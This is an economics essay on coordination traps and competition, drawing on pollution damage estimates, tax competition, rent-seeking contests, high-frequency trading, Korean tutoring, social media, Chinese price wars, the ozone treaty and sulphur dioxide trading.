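Zvi also writes that perfect competition would destroy all of the producers' surplus. He adds that he means economic profit, which changes the conclusion a good deal. Economic profit is what an owner earns beyond the best alternative use of her time and money. Suppose a baker has $60,000 left each year after paying for flour, rent and fuel. If she could earn $55,000 working for somebody else and $5,000 by investing the money tied up in her ovens, her economic profit is zero, but she still has $60,000 to live on. A farmer with unusually good soil earns more than his best alternative would pay, even under perfect competition, because the price has to cover the costs of farming the poorest land in use.

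Most of what sellers lose through competition goes to buyers. If competition lowers the price of a loaf from $5 to $4 and people keep buying a million loaves, they save $1 million, and some people who couldn't afford bread before can now buy it.

Zvi expects wages to fall to subsistence in a world where every market is perfectly competitive. This would happen only if workers were so abundant that employers never had to bid for them, as in the Malthusian model. Otherwise, competition between employers pushes wages up. Brendan Long, a commenter on Zvi's essay, imagines garment workers who own their factory. They still couldn't raise their pay, because their rivals' prices would be the same. Their problem is that they have no better job to go to. Long argues that people escaped such poverty by producing more, while markets became more competitive. Nintil adds that sweatshops usually pay more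 than the other jobs open to their workers, and that this pay has been rising.

A narrower version of Alexander's claim still holds after these corrections. A firm in a competitive market can't afford much that its buyers, workers and investors won't pay for. Competition rewards a plantation for growing safe coffee only if customers can tell which coffee is safe. If the harm falls on people who never deal with the firm, the firm may have no commercial reason to avoid it.

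### Taxing the harm or bargaining over it

Economists call harms to outsiders externalities, and they have two classic remedies for them. Suppose a dye works could treat its waste for $300 a month, and the untreated waste costs a laundry downstream $500 a month. Treatment would leave the two businesses $200 a month better off in total, but the dye works would pay for it and the laundry would get the benefit.

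The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax such harm. If the dye works has to pay a tax of $500 a month for releasing its waste, it will treat the waste for $300 instead. If treatment cost $700, it would pay the tax and go on polluting. That is the better outcome, because it isn't worth spending $700 to prevent $500 of harm.

A tax also helps an owner who wants to pollute less but faces cheaper rivals. Every dye works has to pay it, so none can undercut the others by polluting. In a competitive market most of the cost ends up in the price of dyed cloth, so the people who wear the cloth, rather than the laundry, pay for the damage. But the government has to know how large the damage is and be willing to charge for it.

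Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the two owners might not need a tax. If the dye works has a legal right to pollute, the laundry can offer it $400 a month to treat the waste, and each gains $100. If the laundry has a right to clean water, the dye works must treat the waste at its own expense. The river ends up clean in both cases, and the law determines only who pays. This works only when bargaining is cheap, and Coase thought it often isn't.

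To see why, replace the laundry with 1,000 households that each lose 50 cents a month. The total harm is still $500, but to buy treatment they now have to contribute at least 30 cents each. A household that refuses saves its 30 cents and gets clean water anyway if the others pay. Each household would gain at most 20 cents a month from a deal, so the cost of contacting everybody could easily exceed the benefit.

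Giving the households the legal right doesn't always help. Suppose treatment costs $700, so the best outcome is for the dye works to pollute and compensate the households. The dye works would need consent from all 1,000 households, and any one of them could refuse to sign unless it received most of the $200 the deal would save.

### How much harm US industries caused

Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, estimated how much air pollution damage each US industry caused in 2002. They used a computer model to add one ton of a pollutant at one source and recalculate the damage nationwide to health, crops, buildings and so on. They repeated this for about 10,000 sources and six pollutants, then multiplied the damage per ton by each industry's emissions. Most of the damage came from early deaths, which they valued at $6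 million for an average worker and less for older people, who had fewer years left to live.

They compared the damage with value added, which is what an industry's output sells for minus what the industry pays for materials and services. The table gives some of their results, in 2000 prices and excluding greenhouse gases.

| Industry or sector | Damage per $1 of value added | Total damage in 2002 |
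|---|---|---|
| Waste incineration | $6.72 | $4.9 billion |
| Sewage treatment | $4.69 | $2.1 billion |
| Coal-fired power | $2.20 | $53.4 billion |
| Livestock | $0.56 | $14.8 billion |
| Crops | $0.34 | $15.3 billion |
| Trucking | $0.10 | $9.2 billion |
| All manufacturing | $0.01 | $26.4 billion |
| Finance and insurance | less than $0.01 | close to zero |

*Costs of Air Pollution in the U.S.* (Conversable Economist, 2011) puts the total damage from air pollution at $184 billion, less than 2% of the roughly $10.5 trillion GDP at the time. Most industries did little damage compared with what they produced. Coal-fired power, the main exception, added about $24 billion of value and did more than twice that much damage.

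Estimates of that ratio range from 0.8 to 5.6, depending on how deadly fine particles are and the value placed on a death. Even a ratio above 1 doesn't mean that a country would be better off without the industry. As the American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* explains, coal plants that had to pay for their damage would pollute less and sell less electricity at a higher price. Incinerators and sewage works also provide services worth more than the fees they charge. But pollution was too high. Muller and colleagues calculated that the right limit on sulphur dioxide would have cut the damage from coal plants by about $30 billion a year, at a small extra cost to the plants.

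### How the damage has changed

All of this describes 2002, and the damage has fallen a good deal since. *Fine particulate matter damages and value added in the US economy* (Tschofen, Azevedo and Muller, 2019) found that damage fell by more than 20% between 2008 and 2014, by which time farms were doing more damage than power companies. *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy* (Muller, 2019) estimates that air pollution damage equalled about 30% of output after the Second World War and less than 10% in 2016. Growth alone doesn't explain the improvement, because damage grew faster than output until Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, even though the country was already rich.

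The damage estimates in these studies are not comparable. Stanford University's *How much does air pollution cost us* puts the damage in 2014 at $790 billion, or about 5% of GDP, while the estimate for 2002 is less than 2%. Much of the difference may come from how economists value the deaths of old people. When Muller and colleagues gave every death the same value, their ratios rose about two and a half times.

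The decline may not continue either. Clay and Muller (2019) report in *Recent Increases in Air Pollution* that fine-particle pollution fell 24.2% between 2009 and 2016, then rose 5.5% in the next two years.

New industries can also cause new damage. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates that generating power for US data centres caused about $25 billion of damage in 2025, equal to 5% of what the data-processing industry added to GDP. Greenhouse gases accounted for 80% of the damage. The data centres used about 250 billion kilowatt-hours, so a tax equal to the damage (a Pigouvian tax) would be about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, on top of an average commercial price of 13 cents. If a ton of carbon dioxide causes $50 of damage instead of the $190 Muller assumes, the tax falls to about 4 cents.

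Muller thinks the damage from AI's power use is small compared with the possible benefits. If AI raises GDP by 0.5%, the damage equals 2.4% of the gain. But the gain goes mainly to the companies and their customers, while people downwind and future generations bear the damage.

### When governments compete

A tax on harm needs a government willing to collect it, and governments compete for firms much as firms compete for customers. The average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from about 40% in 1980 to about 23% in the early 2020s, which looks like a race to the bottom. Rates are still far from zero, however, and some countries have raised them, as Britain did in 2023 when it increased its main rate from 19% to 25%.

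Small countries gain more from low taxes than large ones. Suppose companies earn €10 billion in a small country and €1,000 billion in a large one, and both countries tax those profits at 30%. The small country cuts its rate to 10%, and companies shift €50 billion of profits there. Its revenue doubles from €3 billion to €6 billion. The large country loses €15 billion, but matching the cut would cost it €200 billion of its original €300 billion, so it keeps its rate at 30%. Tax competition doesn't trap both countries here, because the small one collects more than it would if both had kept the 30% rate.

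In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for groups with revenue above €750 million a year. Suppose such a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside an exemption for some profit linked to staff and buildings, the group's home country can collect the missing €10 million, and if it doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. The low-tax country therefore does better to collect the €10 million itself, through a domestic top-up tax, than to leave it to foreign treasuries. No country has to trust the others to keep to the minimum, because undercutting it is no longer worthwhile. *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that Ireland, which long attracted companies with a rate of 12.5%, expects €5 billion from the 15% rate in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer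 term.

The agreement has weakened. Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* reports that the Trump administration withdrew from the project in January 2025. Its main objection was that other countries could tax profits made in the US. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on firms and investors from countries with such rules. In June 2025 the G7 countries agreed in principle to exempt corporate groups with US parent companies, and Congress dropped the tax. The OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries that runs the project, published the terms on 5 January 2026. At that point, only the US qualified.

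US groups still have to pay domestic top-up taxes abroad, and Mondaq's *The New Pillar Two Framework* predicts that these taxes will become the main means of enforcement. But low-tax countries had reason to levy them mainly because another country would otherwise collect the money. For US groups, that threat has only partly gone, because the US taxes some foreign profits itself and must give credit for foreign top-up taxes. A country that collects a top-up tax may therefore be taking money from the US Treasury instead of from the company.

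Price (2026), in *The Pillar Two "Side-by-Side" Safe Harbour*, expects Britain to lose some revenue. He also thinks a few multinationals might move their headquarters to the US, though the complexity of its tax system will deter most. The new terms also leave countries freer to offer tax incentives, so some of the competition will probably shift to those incentives.

### Standards that rise

Competition over environmental and safety rules has had different results. In most industries, complying with these rules costs less than a firm gains from being near its customers, suppliers and skilled workers, so few firms move just to escape them. Competition sometimes even raises standards, which the political scientist David Vogel called the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995).

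California has long set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the US. Car makers can't afford to lose so large a market, and separate designs for different states are expensive, so they often build all their cars to the stricter standard. A similar rule elsewhere then costs them little and may hurt rivals who haven't adapted, so they have a reason to support it. Exporters can have the same reason to support strict rules at home. German car makers that already met American standards had less to fear from strict European ones than French and Italian makers of small cars did.

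The effect depends on a large market that firms can't abandon, and on rules about the product itself. California can bar the sale of cars that pollute too much, but inspecting a shirt doesn't reveal whether the factory that made it polluted a river. Profits are even harder to tax, because a company can often move them to another country on paper while still selling to the same customers. This helps explain why car standards rose while tax rates fell. The effect also needs political protection. In 2025 Congress revoked the federal permission California needed for its plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035.

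### Whether the harm is a trap at all

Nintil doubts that the garment maker's problem has much to do with coordination, because real sweatshop owners don't seem to care very much about their workers. If so, low pay and unsafe buildings reflect what the owners want, and they wouldn't sign an agreement to improve conditions even if every rival signed too.

The same objection applies to many kinds of pollution. On Alexander's lake, the fish farms suffer from their own waste, so every owner is better off if all of them filter. By contrast, ten dye works might share a river that none of them draws water from. If all ten treated their waste, each would pay $300 a month and recover only what it could through higher prices. This is a deadlock among the owners and a conflict of interest between them and the people downstream.

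The people downstream may still face a trap, since each household would rather leave a campaign for cleaner water to the others. Mancur Olson's theory of groups predicts that a few firms with a lot of money at stake will organise more easily than many people who each lose a little. The firms can then block a remedy whose benefits would exceed its costs.

Firms can also cooperate when it suits them. Nintil's examples, which it treats as victories over Moloch, include PayPal's 2000 merger with its rival X.com and a cartel that makers of cathode-ray tubes for televisions formed to shrink their declining industry in an orderly way. These were victories for the firms, but cartels usually raise prices for buyers, and in 2012 the European Commission fined the tube makers about €1.47 billion. Competition law deliberately keeps sellers in the trap of competing with each other, because their customers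 benefit. Escaping a trap is clearly good only if the agreement doesn't shift the burden to people outside it.

The industries that did the most damage relative to their size in 2002 also fit the theory of ruthless competition poorly. Local governments own most American sewage works, which have no rivals to undercut them. Many coal plants belonged to utilities with a local monopoly, and regulators let these utilities recover approved costs from their customers, so they could have afforded to pollute less. Farming is much closer to the textbook market, and farmers who spend more on clean air than their neighbours probably risk their livelihoods.

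There is also some evidence of organised resistance, though it is mostly circumstantial. The US government began to develop environmental accounts in 1994, but Congress stopped them. Muller suggests in *Pollution and GDP*, an interview with Resources, that producers may not want official figures to deduct pollution damage from their value added. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Samantaroy (2026) notes in *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* that this matches complaints from industry. The agency says its earlier estimates suggested more precision than the science could support. The estimates are uncertain, as the range for coal plants shows, but leaving out the benefits while still counting the costs to industry makes any rule look worse than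 it is.

The best test of whether competition is forcing firms to cause harm they would rather avoid is whether they support a rule that would bind all of them. Firms that prefer the harm should oppose such a rule even if it is certain to bind their rivals. Support proves little when it comes from a firm that already meets the standard, since it may only want to burden its competitors, but is much better evidence when the firm would have to spend a lot to comply. The same test works for governments. Ireland held out against the global minimum corporate tax until shortly before the final deal in October 2021, as one would expect of a small country that was benefiting from tax competition.

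If monopolies and very profitable companies do as much harm as firms struggling to survive, competition is probably not the main cause. If competition was forcing firms to do harm, their profits should hold steady or rise after a rule against that harm takes effect, and they should want to keep the rule. If the rule went against their interests, they will probably keep lobbying to repeal it, as some industries do with climate policy.

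Which remedy can work depends partly on whether competition forces firms to cause harm or they would choose to anyway. Firms that are forced into it have reason to help design a rule and report rivals who break it, so a regulator may need little more than inspections and modest fines. If firms prefer the harmful practice, someone has to overrule them or pay them to stop, and the people they harm have to be organised enough to make that happen.

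## Contests for rank in rich societies

Some things people compete for stay scarce however rich a country becomes. If output doubles, every family can have more food, heating and travel, but only a tenth of earners can be in the top tenth, and only one child in a class can come first. The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). The parents in Alexander's example who take second jobs to live near good schools are bidding for a positional good, a place at one of those schools. If all of them earn more, house prices go up and the same number of children get in.

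### What rivals spend on a fixed prize

The standard model of such a contest comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who treated it as a lottery. Each rival buys as many tickets as he likes, one of them wins a prize worth V, and the losers don't get their money back. A rival who spends x while the others together spend Y wins with probability x/(x + Y), so his average gain is

V·x/(x + Y) − x

He keeps buying until another dollar's worth of tickets adds only a dollar to his expected winnings, which happens when V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1. With n equal rivals, Y equals (n − 1)x, and therefore

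spending per rival = V(n − 1)/n²

total spending = V(n − 1)/n

If the prize is $100, two rivals spend $25 each, or $50 in all. Ten rivals spend $9 each, or $90 in all, and their chances are the same as if everyone had spent $1. If two rivals agreed to spend only $12.50 each, each would still win half the time and be $12.50 better off. But if one of them keeps the agreement, the other does best by spending about $22.90, which raises his average gain from $37.50 to about $41.80.

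Economic growth affects spending in this model only by changing the value of the prize. Two rivals competing for a $1,000 prize spend $500 in total, and ten spend $900. So if the value people place on rank rises in proportion to their incomes, a rich society spends the same share of its income on the contest as a poor one, though it can afford the loss more easily.

People who worry less about such contests point out that the effort often produces something useful, such as skill or better products. In the model, this reduces the total loss only if somebody else gets the benefit. Suppose each dollar a rival spends on training also gives him skills he values at 50 cents. His net cost of training halves, so ten rivals spend $180 instead of $90 and still lose $90 after subtracting the value of their skills. If outsiders get the 50 cents instead, the rivals still spend $90, but society's loss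 falls to $45.

Rivals in Tullock's lottery don't have to compete, and one of ten who drops out gives up an average gain of only $1. But dropping out does little to reduce total spending, because the other nine still spend about $89 between them. Many real contests are harder to leave, because people who drop out end up worse off than if the contest had never existed.

### Racing to trade shares

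*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studies a contest over speed. When share prices move in Chicago, offers to buy or sell related shares in London are out of date for a moment. Fast traders rush to accept the old offers while the firms that made them rush to cancel. They all see the same news at almost the same time, so a slight advantage in speed decides who succeeds. To gain that advantage, firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and sites on the roofs of exchanges.

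Most market records show only the orders that succeeded. To include failed attempts, Aquilina and colleagues used all 2.2 billion messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other about 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015. They counted a race whenever at least two traders went after the same offer almost simultaneously and one succeeded while another failed. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day on average. The winner usually led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about a fifth of all trading.

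Race profits came to 42p for every £10,000 traded, or about £60 million a year in the UK. At the same rate, race profits worldwide would have been about $4.8 billion in 2018. The estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, mostly depending on how close together in time two attempts must be to count as a race. It also assumes that other stock exchanges resemble London's, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and futures.

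These figures measure the prize, while the waste is what firms spend to win it. In Tullock's lottery, six equal firms competing for $4.8 billion a year would spend five sixths of it, or $4 billion. Real firms might spend a larger share, because luck matters less in a race than in a lottery. Any part they keep as profit isn't wasted, but other investors still pay for it. Most of the prize is therefore probably wasted, though this conclusion comes from theory, not the firms' accounts.

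The useful by-products look small. Computers made trading much cheaper, but most of the saving came before the late 2000s, when firms still measured their speed in thousandths of a second. It is hard to see who benefits when a price adjusts a few millionths of a second sooner. The races also raise investors' trading costs, which Aquilina and colleagues estimate would fall by 17% without them, with a range of 7% to 42%. A firm can stay out of the race, but if it keeps offering to buy and sell shares, faster firms will trade on its outdated offers before it can change them.

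The prize also grows with the market, as one would expect if abundance doesn't end such contests. Race profits rose and fell almost in step with trading volume, and they are estimated at about $7 billion worldwide for 2020, an unusually busy year.

A simple remedy is for exchanges to collect orders for a fraction of a second and match them all together, instead of processing them one at a time in order of arrival, as they do now. Traders would then have to compete on price, and a lead of a few microseconds would be worth almost nothing. No firm would have to trust its rivals to slow down. But the firms that make money from speed have good reason to oppose the change.

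### Private tutoring in South Korea

About three quarters of South Korean schoolchildren take private lessons, and many teenagers attend cram schools until late in the evening. Families spend on average 9.2% of their income per child on education, even though most children go to public schools. In *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2023) asked whether parents spend so much because other parents do.

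Their test used curfews that some provinces imposed between 2009 and 2015, which made cram schools close at 10 or 11 p.m. instead of midnight. A 10 p.m. curfew reduced private education spending among the richest 15% of families by roughly 9% to 14%. Poorer families spent less too, although few of their children had been attending that late. When rich families cut their private education spending by 10%, the share of poorer families' total spending that went to private education fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of about 6%.

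This suggests that families respond to each other, but the evidence is fragile. When Kim and colleagues account for nationwide year-to-year changes, the estimate stays about the same size but is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The curfews might also have changed the prices or courses that cram schools offered to everyone, which would look much the same in the data.

They then built a model in which parents care how their children's education compares with other children's. The model predicts that without this concern, families would have 28% more children, because each child would cost less to educate. In the poorest fifth of families, the share with no children would fall from 5% to less than 1%. The model describes women born in the early 1970s, who had about 1.9 children each. Applying the same 28% increase to South Korea's 2024 fertility rate of about 0.75 gives a rough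 present-day estimate of 0.96, so most of the shortfall below replacement level must have other causes.

In the model, the best policy for current parents combines a 22% tax on private education with a child allowance of $61 a month. It raises births by 11% and cuts education spending by 39%. From the parents' point of view, about two fifths of the spending is therefore excessive. But their children would also learn less, and later generations would be worse off on average. So some of that 39% is investment with real benefits, and the waste is smaller by an unknown amount. The estimate also depends on how strongly parents respond to each other, which the curfew study measured very imprecisely.

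Parents can refuse to pay for tutoring, but their children will still compete with tutored children for university places. In the model, some poor couples leave the contest by having no children. Getting all parents to stop paying for tutoring at once is also difficult. South Korea banned most private tutoring in 1980, but many families hired tutors secretly, and the Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2000. A tax on tutoring would be easier to enforce than a ban, but it has little effect on births in a version of the model where parents compete for scarce college places.

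South Korea is an extreme case, but Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) argue that comparison with other people's children may also help explain low birth rates in other countries.

### Students who would pay to switch off TikTok

A student who stays off TikTok may miss what her classmates are talking about, though she doesn't lose a place to anyone. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments with real money at stake. In a report on more than 1,000 US college students, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) say that fear of missing out is a main reason for using such platforms.

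The researchers first asked students how much their own access to social media was worth to them. In an interview in Marketplace's *New research quantifies why you want to quit social media but can't* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn says they then offered to deactivate the accounts of the student and all her classmates for four weeks, and asked how much she would pay to make that happen or to prevent it.

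Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* reports that TikTok users valued four weeks of their own access at an average of $55 if everyone else stayed on, but would pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for the whole campus. That second average was $43 when students who didn't use TikTok were included. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, gives similar figures from an earlier draft, $59 and $28. The findings for Instagram were similar.

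On average, a user is $24 worse off when everyone on campus has TikTok than when no one does. If she gives it up while the others keep it, she loses another $55 and is $79 worse off. A company or an economist who looked only at the $55 would conclude that TikTok was making her better off.

On these figures, TikTok's net value to its average user is negative, so the apparent $55 benefit is illusory. But the estimate covers students on US campuses and a four-week break. People might pay for a month's rest from something they wouldn't want to lose for good, and a campus shutdown leaves their friends elsewhere on the platform. The amounts also leave out anyone who earns a living from TikTok.

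This trap should be easier to escape than the tutoring contest. Users' valuation of their own access fell from $55 to $39 when fewer people on campus used TikTok. If it keeps falling as others leave, staying will eventually stop being worthwhile, and the rest will leave without a penalty to force them. That makes it a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A family that hires a tutor, by contrast, may gain most when nobody else has one. Australia has tried to arrange a joint exit by law, requiring large platforms since December 2025 to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Children who get around the rule will make it harder for the others to stay off.

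In a 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that luxury brands may work similarly, since people without them can appear to have low status.

### Chinese "involution"

In China, people call exhausting competition that gets nobody ahead *neijuan*, or involution. The word became popular around 2020 among students and office workers who felt they were all working longer hours for the same number of good grades and promotions. In July 2024 the country's leaders began applying it to industry, where makers of cars, solar panels and batteries were building factories faster than demand grew and cutting prices.

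These firms compete for market share, which one firm can gain only if another loses it. Many expect only a few companies to survive and would rather lose money now than give up their place. Local governments also compete, each supporting its own factories with cheap land or credit for the sake of jobs and tax revenue. They have little reason to let those factories close for the benefit of factories in another province. By 2024 China could make about twice as many solar panels a year as the world was installing.

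China's government has tried to enforce restraint. In May 2025 the car maker BYD cut the prices of 22 models by up to 34%, and regulators summoned the big manufacturers. More than a dozen of them soon promised to pay suppliers within 60 days. By delaying payment, they had passed the cost of the price war on to those suppliers. In July, President Xi Jinping chaired a meeting that called for an end to disorderly price-cutting. A revised competition law, in effect since October 2025, forbids online platforms from making merchants sell below cost.

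The results by early 2026 were mixed. Factory prices were 3.6% lower in July 2025 than a year earlier, but only 1.9% lower in December. The campaign may have helped, but prices had been falling since 2022, and year-on-year declines naturally shrink when the previous year's prices were already low. Car makers' profits stayed at around 4% of sales. The clearest change was in polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels, whose price rose by about 50% in the second half of 2025. Polysilicon producers planned to buy up surplus factories and close them. Because a pact to end a price war can easily become a cartel, the market regulator warned them in January 2026 not to fix prices or divide up output.

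The waste is much smaller than the firms' losses, since most of what they lose goes to buyers. Cheap Chinese solar panels have also helped the rest of the world replace coal and gas. The waste is in idle factories and in duplicated work that local subsidies keep going. It could be large, but the price war alone doesn't show how large, because an industry with quickly falling costs will cut its prices even without waste.

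Leaving a market is expensive for a firm that has already paid for its factory, as Zvi argues about ride-hailing companies and airlines. Staying out is cheaper for a firm that hasn't built yet, so ending the subsidies for new plants would probably do more good than setting minimum prices, which would give firms a reason to build even more.

### How growth changes zero-sum beliefs

Growth might also ease these contests by changing how people think about other people's success. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,400 US residents about whether gains for some people usually come at the expense of others. Younger Americans believe this more than older ones, who grew up when the incomes of the poorer half were rising much faster. The difference might be due to that experience of growth or to age itself.

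To separate the two, Chinoy and colleagues used an international survey that asks people to choose a point on a ten-point scale between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". They compared 91,029 people whose countries had grown at different rates during the first 20 years of their lives, allowing for age, country and year of birth. Those who had experienced faster growth gave less zero-sum answers, but the effect is small. Growth of 5% a year instead of none goes with a shift of about a sixth of a point.

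Americans whose families have moved up in income since their great-grandparents' time see the world as less zero-sum, while downward mobility has little clear association with these beliefs. People who grew up in counties where slavery was more common in 1860 see the world as more zero-sum. These are correlations, but they suggest that zero-sum beliefs can outlast the conditions that produced them.

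None of this changes how many first places there are. Someone can rightly believe that trade makes both countries richer and still be in a real contest for rank, such as competing with 30 other applicants for one job. Someone else may mistakenly think that immigrants can prosper only at his expense, even where they are making the whole town richer. Growth may slowly change the second person's mind, but it helps the first only if it makes losing less harmful, for example because the next-best job also pays well.

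Beliefs still affect whether people can escape a trap. In the US survey, people with more zero-sum views are more likely to support both redistribution and limits on immigration, so these beliefs aren't confined to one party. Chinoy and colleagues also use "zero-sum" for negative-sum situations, but the difference matters in negotiations. Two rivals who think their contest is purely zero-sum will see any proposal to spend less as a trick, even though in Tullock's lottery each would gain $12.50 by accepting it.

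## How pollution and overfishing were brought under control, and where they were not

In Sustainability by Numbers' *The Moloch Trap of Environmental Problems*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie argues that nearly all environmental problems are Moloch-style traps and that zero-sum thinking gets in the way of solving them. Farmers who share groundwater, for example, drain it because their neighbours would pump out whatever they left. She sees four ways out: better substitutes, coordination, policy and social stigma. She thinks most problems need several of these at once. A government can hardly ban new petrol cars, for instance, until drivers can buy electric ones.

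Ritchie calls the trap a zero-sum game, though her examples are negative-sum. Her list covers most of the remedies people have tried, but it doesn't explain why a remedy works in one place and fails in another. The trap condition, d < c < nd, helps explain the difference. Here c is the cost of restraint to one party, d is the harm its restraint spares each party, and n is the number of parties. A remedy has to lower c, raise d, reduce n, or add a penalty larger than c − d.

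### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that protects people from harmful sunlight. Ozone loss causes skin cancer and cataracts far from where the CFCs were released, so this looks like a coordination failure involving every country.

The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it was not caught in a coordination trap. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring Americans benefits of $1,373 billion if the US acted alone, or $3,575 billion if other countries joined in (in 1985 dollars; Sunstein 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). The estimated benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the cost, and would still have exceeded it if the agency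 had overestimated them tenfold.

Unlike the US, a much smaller country could lose by cutting CFCs alone. For a country with a hundredth of America's population and CFC use, the cuts would cost $210 million, a hundredth of the American figure. But they would prevent only a hundredth as much ozone loss, for a hundredth as many people, so the benefit would be a ten-thousandth of the American one, or about $137 million. If every country acted, it would gain about $36 billion. The US also needed other countries to act, because their emissions were growing. The agency expected the world to lose 50% of its ozone by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the US acted, and 1.2% with a treaty.

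American shoppers acted first, cutting their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half after the early warnings. This is the closest parallel here to Ritchie's social stigma. Sunstein thinks they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans is no hardship. The US then banned most CFC sprays in 1978. European governments resisted for years, Britain partly to protect the chemical company ICI. Two developments broke the deadlock. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came out in favour of international limits after the industry had made progress on substitutes.

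The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998, and governments later agreed to phase them out completely. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains how the treaty penalized countries that might have preferred to stay out. Members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. As more countries joined, outsiders lost more of their suppliers and customers, so joining became a stag hunt, in which each country wanted to join if the others did. The threat to cut off trade was credible because doing so would also stop production from moving out of member countries, and in the end no member had to carry it out. Rich countries also lowered the cost of complying for poorer ones through a fund, to which they had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

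Barrett adds that the circumstances were unusually favourable. Ozone loss hurt every country, replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were best placed to sell the replacements.

Recovery is slow because CFCs last for decades. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic and 2040 over most of the world. A single year reveals little about this trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026) reports that the 2026 hole was about 5 million square kilometres larger than average for the season, after a sharp drop in temperature high above the South Pole.

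The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although no country admitted to making it. Air measurements pointed to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. Detecting such violations requires instruments, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer. The treaty also has a legal gap, because it exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, on the assumption that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that industrial emissions are now delaying the recovery.

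### Sulphur dioxide

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In the 1970s American power companies met local air standards by building more than 400 tall chimneys, which carried the gas tens or hundreds of miles away. The companies suffered little from the pollution, so this was a conflict between them and the people downwind. Ritchie's "almost every" is therefore too broad. The conflict was also easier to solve than a trap among countries, because one government had authority over everyone involved.

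In 1990 Congress capped sulphur emissions from power plants and gave the plants' owners allowances to emit, which they could sell. Suppose one plant can remove sulphur for $100 a ton and another for $500. If each has to remove a ton, they spend $600 in total. If the first removes two tons and sells its spare allowance to the second for $300, they spend only $200 on removal, and each is $200 better off.

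*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that power plants emitted 15.9 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990, 10.2 million in 2004 and 5.1 million in 2010, well below the final cap of 8.95 million. Trading made the cuts somewhere between 15% and 90% cheaper than requiring each plant to install particular equipment. Plants had to measure their emissions continuously and were fined $2,000 for each ton without an allowance. An allowance cost far less than the fine, at $273 in the government's 2004 auction, so nearly every plant complied.

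The US acid rain programme cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year and brought benefits of $59 billion to $116 billion. More than 95% of the benefits came from people breathing fewer fine particles. Congress had been trying to save lakes and forests, which have recovered much more slowly than people hoped. Luck helped keep costs down, because railways had been free to set their own prices since about 1980, which made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana much cheaper to deliver. The cheaper coal accounts for about a third of the early cuts in emissions.

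The market didn't last. In 2008 a court ruled that the government could not allow unlimited trading between states under a stricter successor programme, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a day. By 2012 it was 56 cents. Other rules and a shift away from coal kept emissions falling anyway. *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026) puts the decline at 96% between 1995 and 2023, but reports that emissions from coal plants then rose 18% in 2025, to 705,000 tons. The government had ordered some plants to stay open past their retirement dates, and demand for electricity was growing. The Environmental Protection Agency calls this cherry-picking a single year, and emissions are still below 5% of their 1990 level. But a remedy that depends on one government lasts only as long as that government supports it.

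### Fisheries

Suppose a crew can land a ton of fish worth $1,000 today or leave it in the sea, where it would grow and breed into $1,500 worth by next year. If 100 equal crews share the fishery, a crew that leaves the fish gets back $15. That satisfies the trap condition, since 15 < 1,000 < 1,500.

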